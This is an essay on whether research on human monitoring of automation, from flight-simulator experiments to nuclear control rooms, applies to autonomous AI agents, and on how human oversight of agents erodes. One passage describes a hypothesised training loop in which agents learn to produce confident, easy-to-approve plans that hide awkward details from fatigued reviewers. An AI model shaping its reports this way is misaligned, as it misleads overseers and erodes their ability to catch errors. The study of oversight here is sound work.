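# Will what we know about people and automation hold for more autonomous and more capable AI?

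## What was learned from cruise control, navigation aids and autopilots

In automation, a machine does a fixed task that a person used to do, such as holding a car's speed or an aircraft's altitude. Human factors, the field that studies how people work with such machines, developed around cockpits, control rooms and factories. The field exists because, after a task is automated, someone usually still has to watch the machine and step in when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that this remaining job can be harder than the original one.

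*History and future of human-automation interaction* (Janssen, Donker and colleagues, 2019) searched fifty years of one of the field's journals and found 218 articles on automation. Many of the early articles dealt with computerised psychological tests and programs for capturing what experts know. Later ones covered power plants, flight monitoring, robots and cars. The users changed too. Pilots and plant operators train for years on their equipment, while someone who buys a car with driver assistance may have no training and only a vague idea of the system's limits.

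The newest kind of automation is the AI agent, which pursues a person's goal through many steps, choosing and taking actions itself. Researchers disagree about whether the findings on earlier automation hold for it. Some expect the known patterns to continue and grow stronger. Others think an autonomous AI is a different kind of partner, and a third view is that the problems end once nobody needs to supervise. All sides argue from or against the same older research.

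### The basic terms

A human failure mode is a recurring way that people fail at their part of the work they share with automation. The best known is automation complacency, which means monitoring a reliable system too little to notice when it fails. For example, someone who pays bills automatically and stopped reading their bank statements years ago will not notice when the electricity company charges them twice in one month.

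Automation bias is following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A spelling checker can cause both. A writer might accept a wrong correction to a surname, which is called an error of commission, and leave "form" where "from" should be because it wasn't underlined, which is called an error of omission. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, but it occurs when a person is watching a machine do a job, while automation bias occurs when the person still makes the decision with the machine's help.

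The out-of-the-loop problem occurs when people are slow or unable to take over from a system because they have not been following what it does. A driver whose mind has wandered during an hour of cruise control needs a moment to work out what is happening when it cuts out on a hill. Skill loss happens more slowly, as people stop practising an ability because a system does the task for them. For example, a commuter who relies on her phone for directions cannot find her way across her own city when the battery dies.

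Behavioural adaptation is a change in how people act because an aid is present. Brain on Board's *Behavioural Adaptation*, a page on a Canadian road-safety site, defines it more narrowly, as only unintended changes with bad consequences for safety. Its examples include driving faster in bad weather because the car has traction control. The wider definition is more useful here because it leaves open whether the change does harm. For example, a driver could use the attention that an aid frees up to watch the road ahead.

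Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. A person who plans a picnic around tomorrow's forecast but ignores the one for ten days out has roughly calibrated trust in a weather app. Trusting both forecasts equally would mean trusting at least one of them too much or too little.

### Watching a machine that seldom changes

The term "complacency" was first used to assign blame. In the 1970s NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of aircraft incidents, used it as a category for crews who relaxed on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Classifying incidents this way cannot show that reliable equipment makes people inattentive. Showing that required experiments that varied the equipment's reliability and counted the failures people missed.

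Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments with 40 people, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Participants completed four half-hour sessions of a simulated flight on a personal computer. An earlier technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), describes in detail what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

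Participants simultaneously kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and supervised four gauges that a program was already monitoring. In every ten-minute block, sixteen faults pushed a pointer away from its normal position. When the program caught a fault, a red light came on and the program corrected the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the stray pointer and press a key. The experimenters had told participants that the program was imperfect and that catching the faults it missed was part of their job.

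For some participants, the program caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The steady and alternating conditions did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all eleven later blocks. After the fourth block, people with the alternating program caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with the steady program stayed at a low level. For the last twenty minutes, the experimenters switched the program off to mimic a total failure. The steady group then improved but still did not reach the alternating group's level.

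Other explanations for the alert group's accuracy mostly fail. The group did not respond more slowly, and it did no worse at tracking or fuel management. The two groups had also detected faults equally well when everyone worked by hand.

Among people with a steady program, it made no significant difference whether the program caught 87.5% of faults or 56.25%. This is surprising, because the less reliable program missed seven faults every ten minutes, and one would expect people to watch it closely. The experimenters favoured an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and do not revisit that view while the device keeps behaving the same way. On this reading, people monitor the program poorly because its behaviour is constant. But if the groups were of equal size, only six people had each steady program, so the lack of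 a significant difference is weak evidence that the level of reliability is irrelevant. Both levels were also far below those of real cockpit equipment. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that even with automation that is at least 99% reliable, complacency could limit people's performance when it fails completely, but the experiment did not test a program that reliable.

### Where the attention goes

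In the 1993 work, Parasuraman and colleagues found that when the gauges were people's only job, they caught the program's misses very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the program was steady or variable. So boredom with a reliable machine cannot fully explain why people missed failures, since they missed them when they also had something else to do.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) builds a general account on this kind of evidence. It found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. The manual joystick task needs a correction every second or the target drifts, while the automated gauge task needs nothing most of the time. People therefore attend to the joystick and rarely glance at the gauges, so they can miss a fault that lasts ten seconds. The same reasoning explains bias.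 A person who has been given a recommendation looks at less of the underlying information, and so is less likely to notice anything that contradicts it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and bias are overlapping results of how people allocate attention, and that both occur in experts as well as novices.

The habit also reinforces itself. As long as no failure comes to light, checking less has no apparent downside and frees time for other work, so the person has reason to check even less. Much of this is sensible. Somebody who stared constantly at an instrument that is almost never wrong would neglect the rest of the aircraft, and even someone who divided their attention perfectly would miss an occasional failure. The behavior is harder to defend this way in the case of the steady 56% program, because someone allocating attention well would have gone back to watching it.

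Returning to manual control caused less trouble than the idea of the out-of-the-loop problem might suggest, at least after short periods of automation. In the other experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 young adults do ten minutes of fully manual work, ten minutes with one of the three tasks automated, and ten minutes of manual work again, four times over. Automating one task tended to help with the others, though the benefit shrank with practice. Performance showed no lasting decline when people took the task back, even though they had followed it only loosely while it was automated. Asked afterwards, they reported half of the small irregularities in the tracking, 40% of those in the gauges and a quarter of those in the fuel system. Ten minutes may be too short for someone to lose track of a task, and the researchers said that longer periods remained to be tested.

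On the road, drivers often take up the competing task because the aid is there. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) maintains both a speed and a chosen gap to the car in front. Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004) put 18 experienced drivers on a test track behind a lead vehicle. Each drove under three conditions, in an order that varied between drivers: without ACC, keeping a gap of about two seconds; with ACC set to a gap of 1.4 seconds; and with ACC set to a gap of 2.4 seconds. The drivers also had to locate items, as a secondary task, and detect hazards.

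With adaptive cruise control (ACC) on, the drivers located significantly more items per minute and responded more slowly to the hazards. Their position in the lane also varied more, even though ACC controls only speed and they were still steering themselves.

During the long-gap drive, the experimenters simulated a failure of the ACC. The drivers' trust had risen with use, and the failure did not lower it. Their experience of the system amounted to one session on a track, so a single failure was a lot of information, and calibrated trust should have fallen. Drivers who tend to attribute events to outside forces took longer to intervene than drivers who credit their own actions, and thrill-seeking drivers showed larger changes in attention and lane-keeping. With 18 participants, the study is weak evidence for these personality differences. The experimenters also assigned the secondary task,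 so the study shows that drivers will use freed attention for a task they are given, but not that they look for one in everyday driving.

### Following wrong directions

Navigation aids fail in a different way, since the driver keeps doing all the driving. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, studied the worst cases. They found no official database of such accidents, so they used newspaper reports, a method borrowed from public health. They searched LexisNexis for English-language stories from 2010 onwards and found 408 relevant articles. Removing opinion columns and duplicates left 158 reports, each on a separate incident. Two coders with degrees in both geography and computer science classified them.

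The incidents killed 52 people, and 23 of the incidents without a death caused serious injuries. Ninety of the incidents in the news reports were crashes, and in 51 of those (57%) the car hit something other than a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. Such single-vehicle collisions made up 15% of a representative American sample of crashes known to the police. Walls, buildings, guardrails and low bridges, most of which a driver can see, accounted for 42% of the crashes in the news reports and less than 2% in the American data.

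Of the incidents for which the coders could identify a technical cause, a little over half (64) involved a road that was on the map but had missing or wrong details about its width, its surface or the height of the bridge across it. The route therefore looked equally good for a sedan and a truck, since the map shows the same blue line over an impassable track as over a motorway. This is a silent error, a mistake that nothing in the output or the automatic checks reveals.

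Some drivers could have caught the error from their own knowledge of the area. But of the incidents in which the coders could tell whether the driver was local, 78% involved people from elsewhere. One woman who drove into a swamp said she had assumed the road was fine because she did not know the area. Another driver, at night, followed an instruction to turn right where a motorway ramp runs beside a railway line, and drove onto the tracks. A train destroyed the car ten kilometres later, after he had jumped out. The 78% is inflated because people use navigation aids more when they are away from home, but a local would have known about the tracks.

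Not all 158 cases show automation bias. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, and in five of those the driver was using a feature that the journey did not require. One was zooming in on the map. Any screen in a car poses this danger, and wrong advice played no part. Newspapers are also more likely to report deaths than inconvenience, so the share of fatal cases is probably too high, and Lin and colleagues did not know how many incidents went unreported. The study has no count of journeys and no comparison with drivers using paper maps, who also got lost and hit bridges. It therefore cannot give the risk per trip or show whether navigation aids have made driving more dangerous overall, but it gives a good picture of how people get into trouble with them. *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, from the Swiss National Science Foundation, describes an everyday example, a hiking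 trail at Herisau where cars and delivery vans keep getting stuck on a steep gravel road that is closed to vehicles.

### Rejecting a useful aid

People also err in the other direction. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting or underusing it "disuse". They used "abuse" for when designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator.

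False alarms are the common cause of disuse, and they often come from a neglected base rate, the frequency of the condition that the alarm is supposed to detect. Take an alarm that catches 99% of real faults and goes off wrongly in only 1% of the checks where nothing is the matter. If one check in a thousand involves a real fault, the probability that a given alarm is genuine is

(0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09.

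Even when a detector is 99% accurate, about ten in eleven of its alarms can be false if the danger it detects is rare enough. People who take the battery out of a smoke alarm near the toaster have correctly learned that most of its alarms are false, but it can no longer warn them of a real fire.

Adding warnings to reduce complacency can lead to disuse. If a designer makes a system flag every doubtful case, there will be fewer silent errors but more false alarms, and users may start ignoring the flags. It is easy to get people to trust a system less, but they need information about where it fails to trust it less in the right places. Neither the green light on the simulated gauges nor the line on the navigation screen gave them that information.

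### Autonomy and capability

Discussions of AI often conflate autonomy and capability. Autonomy is how much a system does between points of human involvement. Capability is the difficulty and variety of the tasks it can do well, whether or not it acts on its own. Four familiar systems show that one can increase without the other.

| System | Autonomy | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation aid | Low: it proposes a route, and the driver makes every turn | Narrow: it finds routes very quickly and does little else |
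| Cruise control | Moderate: it can hold a speed for an hour without input | Very low: it regulates one quantity |
| Chatbot | Low: it gives one reply, and the person decides what to do with it | High: it handles questions on almost any subject |
| Coding agent | High: it can plan, edit files and run tests through many steps before a person looks | High, above all in software |

The degree of automation is how much of a task, from gathering information to acting, a machine does instead of a person. A navigation aid does much of the work of finding and choosing a route, but none of the driving. Researchers have compared degrees of automation extensively in cars, where drivers can hand over control of speed, then steering, then most of the job of watching the road.

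The older failure modes line up fairly well with the two scales, autonomy and capability. Complacency and the out-of-the-loop problem belong with autonomy because they arise only when the machine works for a stretch of time while the person does not. Following bad advice belongs with capability because it happens only when a system's advice is generally good enough to be worth following, and it becomes harder to avoid as the advice goes beyond what the user could have worked out alone. Cruise control has autonomy but hardly any capability, while a chatbot has capability but hardly any autonomy. A coding agent has both, and none of the three studies looked at a system like that.

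METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has the most widely cited measure of how far such systems have come. Its "50% time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes, GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Two months later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* corrected the method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Even if Opus 4.5's value fell by the full 20%, it would still be more than seventy times GPT-4's. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers its measurements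 in that range unreliable because its task suite has too few tasks that are long enough.

A model with a five-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so a supervisor who needs 99% success has to look at much shorter tasks. The five hours are not how long the model ran or how long anyone could safely leave it alone. METR's tasks also come mostly from software and related technical work and have clear criteria for success, which many office tasks lack. The horizon is closer to a measure of capability than of autonomy, because people choose how long to leave an agent unattended, and they may choose a longer or shorter time than the horizon would justify.

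### When an old finding transfers

None of the three studies included a system that writes software or plans a project, so applying their findings to AI agents is extrapolation. A finding transfers only if the mechanism behind it still operates in the new setting, and similar-looking behaviour is not enough to show that it does. Each finding has to be checked separately.

Behavioural adaptation readily carries over to AI agents. Automation frees attention that people then use for something else, as when someone starts an agent and then answers e-mail. It is less clear whether the out-of-the-loop problem carries over. A driver whose cruise control fails has seconds to respond, as did the participants with the stray pointer. Someone who receives an agent's finished code can often take an afternoon to review it, but the time pressure returns when the agent acts on live systems as it goes. Skill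 loss can only affect people who have the skill, so it applies to the experienced programmer who delegates but not to the manager who never learned to program.

Complacency is the hardest effect to predict for AI agents. In Parasuraman's experiments, people stayed alert when the program's reliability varied, and an AI agent's reliability varies from task to task. But the participants could see the variation, because each miss moved a pointer on a screen in front of them. If an agent's mistakes are silent, its reliability can vary widely without the person noticing.

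The experiment also depended on people recognising the fault whenever they looked at the gauge. They caught nearly every fault when they had no other job to do, so a lack of attention could explain the ones they missed when they did. A person checking an agent's work in a field they don't know may give it their full attention and still miss the errors.

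## The view that the same patterns will continue and grow stronger

A person who checks an agent's work with full attention can still miss the errors, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983. She argued that automation makes the person's remaining job harder, for reasons that don't depend on the machine being simple. People who expect the old patterns to continue rely on this argument more than on any single experiment.

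### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Bainbridge describes a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. But designers make errors too, and these can become a major source of trouble in running the plant. Designers also can't automate everything, so the operator is left with the jobs nobody knew how to automate, often with little support for doing them.

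Operators of automatic systems mostly watch the system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires skills they have stopped using. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots the target and corrects. A formerly experienced operator who has only been watching may now perform like the beginner. Operators also usually have to take over when something unusual is happening, which requires more skill than an average day.

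Knowledge of the plant fades in a similar way. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. Even a skilled operator needs time to learn the plant's current state. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over an automated plant in an emergency can't do that.

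Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

The part of the argument most relevant to AI is about decisions. Companies install computers because they can decide faster than people and consider more factors. The operator therefore can't check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting the computer's. Bainbridge called monitoring such decisions "an impossible task".

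She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice during normal work. Simulators help, but they can't include faults that nobody has anticipated.

This is a short theoretical paper, and much of it concerns emergencies. Bainbridge remarked at the end that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. People who review an agent's finished work often have enough time. But time is less help to a lawyer checking a contract if she hasn't drafted one in years, or if the agent's grasp of the relevant law is better than hers. So the parts of the argument about lost skill and superior machine judgement transfer to AI agents more easily than the part about people having to take over suddenly.

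*Automation, artificial intelligence and robotics*, a journal editorial marking the paper's fortieth anniversary, reports that Baxter and colleagues reviewed the ironies in 2012 and found them still relevant. They singled out skill loss and the difficulty of monitoring sophisticated systems in real time.

### Endsley's conundrum and the five ironies of AI

Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, turned this line of thought into a general rule in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). She argued that the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less its overseers know about what is going on and the less likely they are to be able to take over, and she called this the automation conundrum. She calls the knowledge they lose situation awareness, which means noticing what matters, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.

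More automation, in her sense, means that a machine handles more functions, runs for longer, has more control or carries out longer sequences of tasks. Switching from a chatbot to an agent increases all four. If the conundrum holds for agents, each improvement makes the usual result better and the supervisor less able to deal with the exceptions. But the rule predicts only that awareness falls, not by how much, and a system could improve so much that its rare failures do less total harm even though people handle each one worse.

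In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) argued that the older problems apply to AI because they come from the change in the person's role, which building the machine differently does not undo. She then described five further ironies, some newer than others.

Endsley's claim that more capable AI leaves people worse at compensating for its shortcomings is an old one. Someone who feels unsure of a situation normally slows down and looks around, but people are bad at noticing when they have lost track. She cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness were only very weakly related to objective measures of it. She acknowledges that this happens with all automation but expects it to be worse with AI because AI operates in more situations and is harder to understand.

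Two of the ironies combine an old problem with a new one. The first is that more intelligent systems are harder to understand. Autopilots have long surprised pilots, but an autopilot follows rules that engineers wrote. An AI system that learned from data has no explicit rules to read, and its behaviour may change after users have got used to it. The second is that a more intelligent system's limitations and biases are harder to see. People already anchored on the recommendations of older decision aids, starting from the recommendation and looking for reasons to agree or disagree. Machine learning adds hidden biases from training data, which even the developers may not know about.

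The irony about natural language applies only to AI. An instrument reading often comes with clues about how far to trust it, such as its source, its age and whether another instrument contradicts it. A chatbot blends many sources into equally confident prose without those clues. Endsley cites a 2023 test in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics associated with misinformation. That rate describes an early chatbot, but the missing clues are still a problem when errors are rarer, because readers then see fewer obvious mistakes that would make them cautious.

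The remaining irony, that AI is "still not that intelligent", was a judgement about the systems of early 2023 and has held up poorly. Endsley doubted that generative AI could do much more than recombine its source material, but METR's time horizons have since grown from minutes to hours. The judgement matters to her case because it is her reason for expecting that people will have to stay involved. If AI stops needing correction, people's reduced ability to provide it will matter much less.

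### AI agents and their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to present AI agents. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has her own work to do, but she is also supposed to approve the agent's actions, judge whether they are safe and keep track of its plan. The agent produces reasoning, records of tool use and exchanges with other programs faster than she can review them. After enough permission requests, she stops looking closely at what she approves, which is known as approval fatigue. Developers overseeing coding agents also take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

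The agent's user has too much to look at, nearly all of it fine, whereas operators in Bainbridge's control room went hours with almost nothing happening. In both cases a rare fault is hidden among normal activity, but a finding about watching a quiet display doesn't automatically apply to someone clicking through a hundred requests.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a step that older automation didn't have. An ordinary autopilot could make a pilot inattentive, but it didn't learn from that inattention, whereas AI companies train models partly on how people respond to them. A rested reviewer might reject a flawed plan that a tired reviewer approves because the explanation reads well. If the developer treats that approval as a sign of success, training will favour plans that are easy to approve, with confident summaries and few awkward details. The next reviewer has even less reason to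 stop and think.

They describe this loop as a possibility and don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent. The loop would also matter less where developers train on something other than human approval, such as whether a program produces the right output. Mitchell and colleagues note that companies are moving towards feedback from AI models, though they see this as another reason to doubt that human feedback will keep correcting these systems.

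One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas the user of an agent has to authorise actions while the plan is still unfolding. They add that the systems are changing faster than people can adapt. These arguments explain why adapting to agents should be harder, but they don't show that people will fail.

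The claim about oversight is also broader than some of the evidence for it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity, but those people were using AI to do a task, not supervising it. Someone who thoroughly reviews an agent's work at least practises reviewing. A more accurate claim would be that people lose the ability to oversee a task when they stop doing it themselves and stop properly checking the AI's work.

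Several remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose fit this narrower claim. Organisations could have people regularly do the work without AI, or record their own answer before they see the agent's. They could also plant known errors in the agent's output to test whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge had warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Reviewers might not lose trust in the agent if they were told in advance that some errors would be planted, and told afterwards which errors were the agent's own.

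### When it makes sense not to check

Someone who approves an agent's work without reading it isn't necessarily being careless. A check pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the work contains an error, d is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the cost of checking.

Take an agent that processes expense claims, with invented numbers. The agent gets 2% of claims wrong. A clerk who checks a claim finds 80% of the errors. An error that gets through costs $100, and a check costs $2 of the clerk's time. The expected benefit of a check is 0.02 × 0.8 × $100 = $1.60, which is less than $2, so the clerk is right to skip it. The same is true of the next claim and the one after that. Over a thousand claims, the invented numbers give:

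| | Check every claim | Check none |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | $2,000 | $0 |
| Errors that get through | 4 | 20 |
| Loss from those errors | $400 | $2,000 |
| Total cost | $2,400 | $2,000 |

Without checks, five times as many errors get through, but the company still saves $400. A large number of uncaught errors therefore doesn't prove that anyone made a bad decision. The result would be different if errors compounded, for example if the agent copied a wrong account code into every later claim. It would also be different for the employees if they bore the losses while the company saved the clerk's time.

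Now suppose the clerk has the same agent pay suppliers, and a payment to the wrong account loses $50,000. If the other numbers stay the same, a check is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $800 and still costs $2. If she skips it out of habit, she gives up $798 on average, about twice what she saved on all thousand expense claims. She probably won't notice the problem quickly, because with a 2% error rate she has a better than even chance of making thirty unchecked payments without an error, and each correct payment will make skipping the check seem safer.

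Endsley drew a similar distinction between tasks in an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*. She said people can live with a recommendation for a film they don't like, but the problems start in high-risk industrial settings. Someone who uses one agent for both kinds of task has to remember to change how carefully they check its work, even though the agent may look the same in both.

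When an agent improves, checking less is often the right response. A check pays only if the possible loss is greater than c / (p × d), which is $125 for the expense claims. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.2%, the threshold rises to $1,250. If the clerk then gets so little practice that she finds only 40% of errors, the threshold doubles to $2,500, and it makes sense for her to check even less.

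The formula therefore leaves out part of the value of a check. Checking one claim keeps the clerk in practice and helps her estimate how often the agent is wrong. If she decides about each claim separately, she will ignore both benefits. This may be the strongest argument for continuity, because it doesn't assume that people are lazy or irrational. They can make a long series of sensible decisions and end up unable to do an important check.

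### What eighteen experiments found

Experiments can show whether more automation makes people worse at dealing with failures. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments on tasks from areas such as aviation and process control. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers looked at how well people did the main task while the automation worked and after it broke down completely, how well they did side tasks, how heavy they found the workload, and their situation awareness.

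Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a correlation between the degree of automation and the result. A correlation of +1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse performance.

When the automation worked, the average correlation was +0.51 across 16 experiments, and after a breakdown it was −0.34 across nine. More automation also tended to go with lower situation awareness (an average of −0.29 across 11 experiments), although four experiments found no effect and two found the opposite. People tended to report less workload with more automation, but the results varied a lot.

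Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on research needs, includes it among the findings that may be relevant when people work with AI.

The evidence on failure is weaker than the name suggests. Only five of the nine experiments found that people with more automation did worse after a breakdown. The researchers also reported that the harm was much greater when a machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Six experiments covered this change, and for these the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But only two of the six had measured that performance, and Manzey and Onnasch were involved in both, so the evidence is limited and comes from one group. If the result is right, it is bad news for people overseeing AI agents, which by definition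 choose their own actions.

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. The breakdowns were also fairly easy to recognise, since the automation stopped working and people had to do the task by hand. An AI agent's failure can be a silent error, which the person has to discover before trying to fix it. The correlation for breakdowns is little evidence of how well people discover such errors. The correlation for situation awareness is somewhat more relevant, because some of the experiments counted automation bias as a sign of lost awareness.

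### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that results from these experiments would hold in complex workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they had expert operators perform realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant, which reproduces the whole control room. If the lumberjack effect were general, more automation should have helped the operators in routine work and hurt them when the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning found no such trade-off.

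Jamieson and Skraaning had doubts before this experiment. Their presentation *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) is about their loss of faith in such predictions. It lists a series of automation studies that began in 1997, most of them in the same simulator laboratory in Norway.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the meta-analysis. They argued that features of the simulation, the measures and the results limited what the experiment could show. They conceded in the title that the degree of automation had no effect in this experiment, but a missing effect counts against the theory only if the experiment had a fair chance of detecting it. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five points of the critique and stood by their conclusion.

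Jamieson and Skraaning explained the deeper disagreement in an exchange with David Kaber, another automation researcher. They argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict from their parts. They therefore said researchers should study complex workplaces directly and develop principles from what they find, instead of deriving predictions from laboratory experiments.

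One nuclear study, however, supports part of the lumberjack account. Tao (2021) compared emergency procedures with different degrees of automation. With highly automated procedures, operators performed well and had a lower mental workload, but their situation awareness fell. The study doesn't show that this loss of awareness would have made them worse at handling an automation failure.

After this exchange, the lumberjack effect can no longer be treated as a law that covers every workplace, but it remains a tendency found mostly in students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning's result is a good reason to doubt that more automation always makes failures worse, but a weaker reason to think that AI agents are safe from the problem. Nuclear operators have years of training, colleagues in the room, written procedures and alarms that other people designed for them. Someone who has an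 agent reorganise a company's customer records may have none of these. In that respect, the typical user of an AI agent is closer to the students than to the operators.

On the other hand, an agent working across a company's software is the kind of complex system Jamieson and Skraaning had in mind. Its failures may depend on details of that company that no laboratory task reproduces. We therefore can't use a number such as −0.34 to predict how much worse a particular agent's supervisor will do. The nuclear result does suggest that training and a well-designed workplace might prevent some of the harm, although the experiment didn't establish what protected the operators, or whether anything did.

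### Whether the concepts are wrong

In *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (2024), the safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker object to how the field of human factors thinks about people. They trace the problem to the early 1950s, when the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed comparing what people and machines each do best. In their view, the field has treated people as unreliable machine parts ever since. It tries to make what people do less variable through training, procedures and automation, even though systems mostly work because people vary what they do to deal with situations the designers didn't foresee.

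They describe anaesthetic teams who received a new system for monitoring patients during heart operations. Its standard set-up made rapid changes in blood pressure hard to follow. The teams worked out an elaborate way to reconfigure the display before every operation, and came to call the result the "normal" screen. Hollnagel and Dekker would call the designers' picture of the job "work-as-imagined" and what the teams did "work-as-done". A study that counted departures from the official set-up as errors would have mistaken the teams' solution for the problem.

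This criticism applies to some terms in automation research, such as "complacency", which began as a term of blame. When the clerk skips checks on $100 expense claims, only a designer who assumed she would read every claim would call that a human failure mode.

Hollnagel and Dekker also reject what they call the substitution principle, the assumption that a machine can replace a person in one part of a job without changing the rest. The degree of automation can look like a version of this mistake, since it treats work as a set of tasks that designers can assign to either a person or a machine. The National Academies report summarises the replies that Kaber and Endsley had made to earlier criticisms of this kind. They argued that scales of automation describe the different ways people and machines can share control, that the division can change from moment to moment, and that designers have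 to decide who does what with or without a scale.

A better answer is that the experiments compare people using one degree of automation with people using another, and neither group has to be compared to a perfect machine, so the case for continuity doesn't need the picture of people that Hollnagel and Dekker attack. If one group misses more faults than the other, the difference is real whatever researchers call it. Bainbridge herself had complained that giving people and machines the tasks each does best ignores how the two work together and how people keep up their skills.

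Hollnagel and Dekker accept Bainbridge's ironies and offer no new data against her argument. Their example of the Boeing 737 MAX supports her. Two of these aircraft crashed after software pushed the nose down, and the pilots couldn't adapt because they had not been told the software existed. If human adaptability keeps complex systems working, as Hollnagel and Dekker believe, then people need enough knowledge and practice to adapt, and Bainbridge worried that automation takes these away.

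## The view that autonomous AI is a different kind of partner

Hollnagel and Dekker objected to the view of people in human factors research, while other researchers think the field's view of machines is out of date. Its experiments mostly used machines that did one thing in one way, such as the program that watched four gauges. In 2018 Ewart de Visser, Richard Pak and Tyler Shaw argued that people were moving from using computers as tools to having relationships with autonomous systems that act on their behalf. They wanted designers to treat these relationships as similar to those between two people.

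The view that autonomous AI is a different kind of partner began as a theoretical argument. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* that researchers were only beginning to work out why people might experience autonomy differently from automation. The best case for the view is based on how AI agents differ from older machines, because each difference is a reason to doubt that a particular finding about automation will still hold.

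### Five differences

People give an AI agent its task in ordinary language, often before they have settled what they want. In the gauge experiments, the researchers knew about every fault and could count those that people missed. If a manager asks an agent to summarise customer complaints for the board, nobody has a list of faults to count. She may realise only when she reads the summary that she wanted old and new complaints kept apart. This makes it hard to measure complacency as a rate of missed faults. It also changes what reliability means, because an agent's success rate depends on what people ask for and how clearly they ask.

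The National Academies call this goal-based control, because the person supplies only a high-level goal. They expected it to reduce workload, but warned that people might lose awareness as tasks queue up, and so be less likely to notice when they should step in. Earlier forms of automation raised the same concern.

An agent also chooses its own means. Cruise control has one way of holding a speed, but an agent asked to cut a company's storage bill could compress files, move them to a cheaper service or delete the old ones. That freedom undermines the reassuring finding that people in the 1992 experiment took tasks back without lasting trouble, because those people got back the same tasks they had handed over. Someone who takes over from the storage agent halfway gets a task that the agent has reorganised, perhaps in a way she would never have chosen. But an agent may also recover from a failure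 by trying another method, which cruise control can't do.

The agent's behaviour depends on the wording of the request, the files it has and the version of the model it runs on. Langer's idea that people stop revising their view of a device while it behaves consistently may not apply if the developer replaces the model every few months. A user who has seen an agent read a hundred handwritten invoices correctly has learned about the old model, so an update can suddenly make her trust too high or too low. The setting can also change, and *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) points out that models may do badly on data unlike their training data, which is a particular problem where conditions keep shifting.

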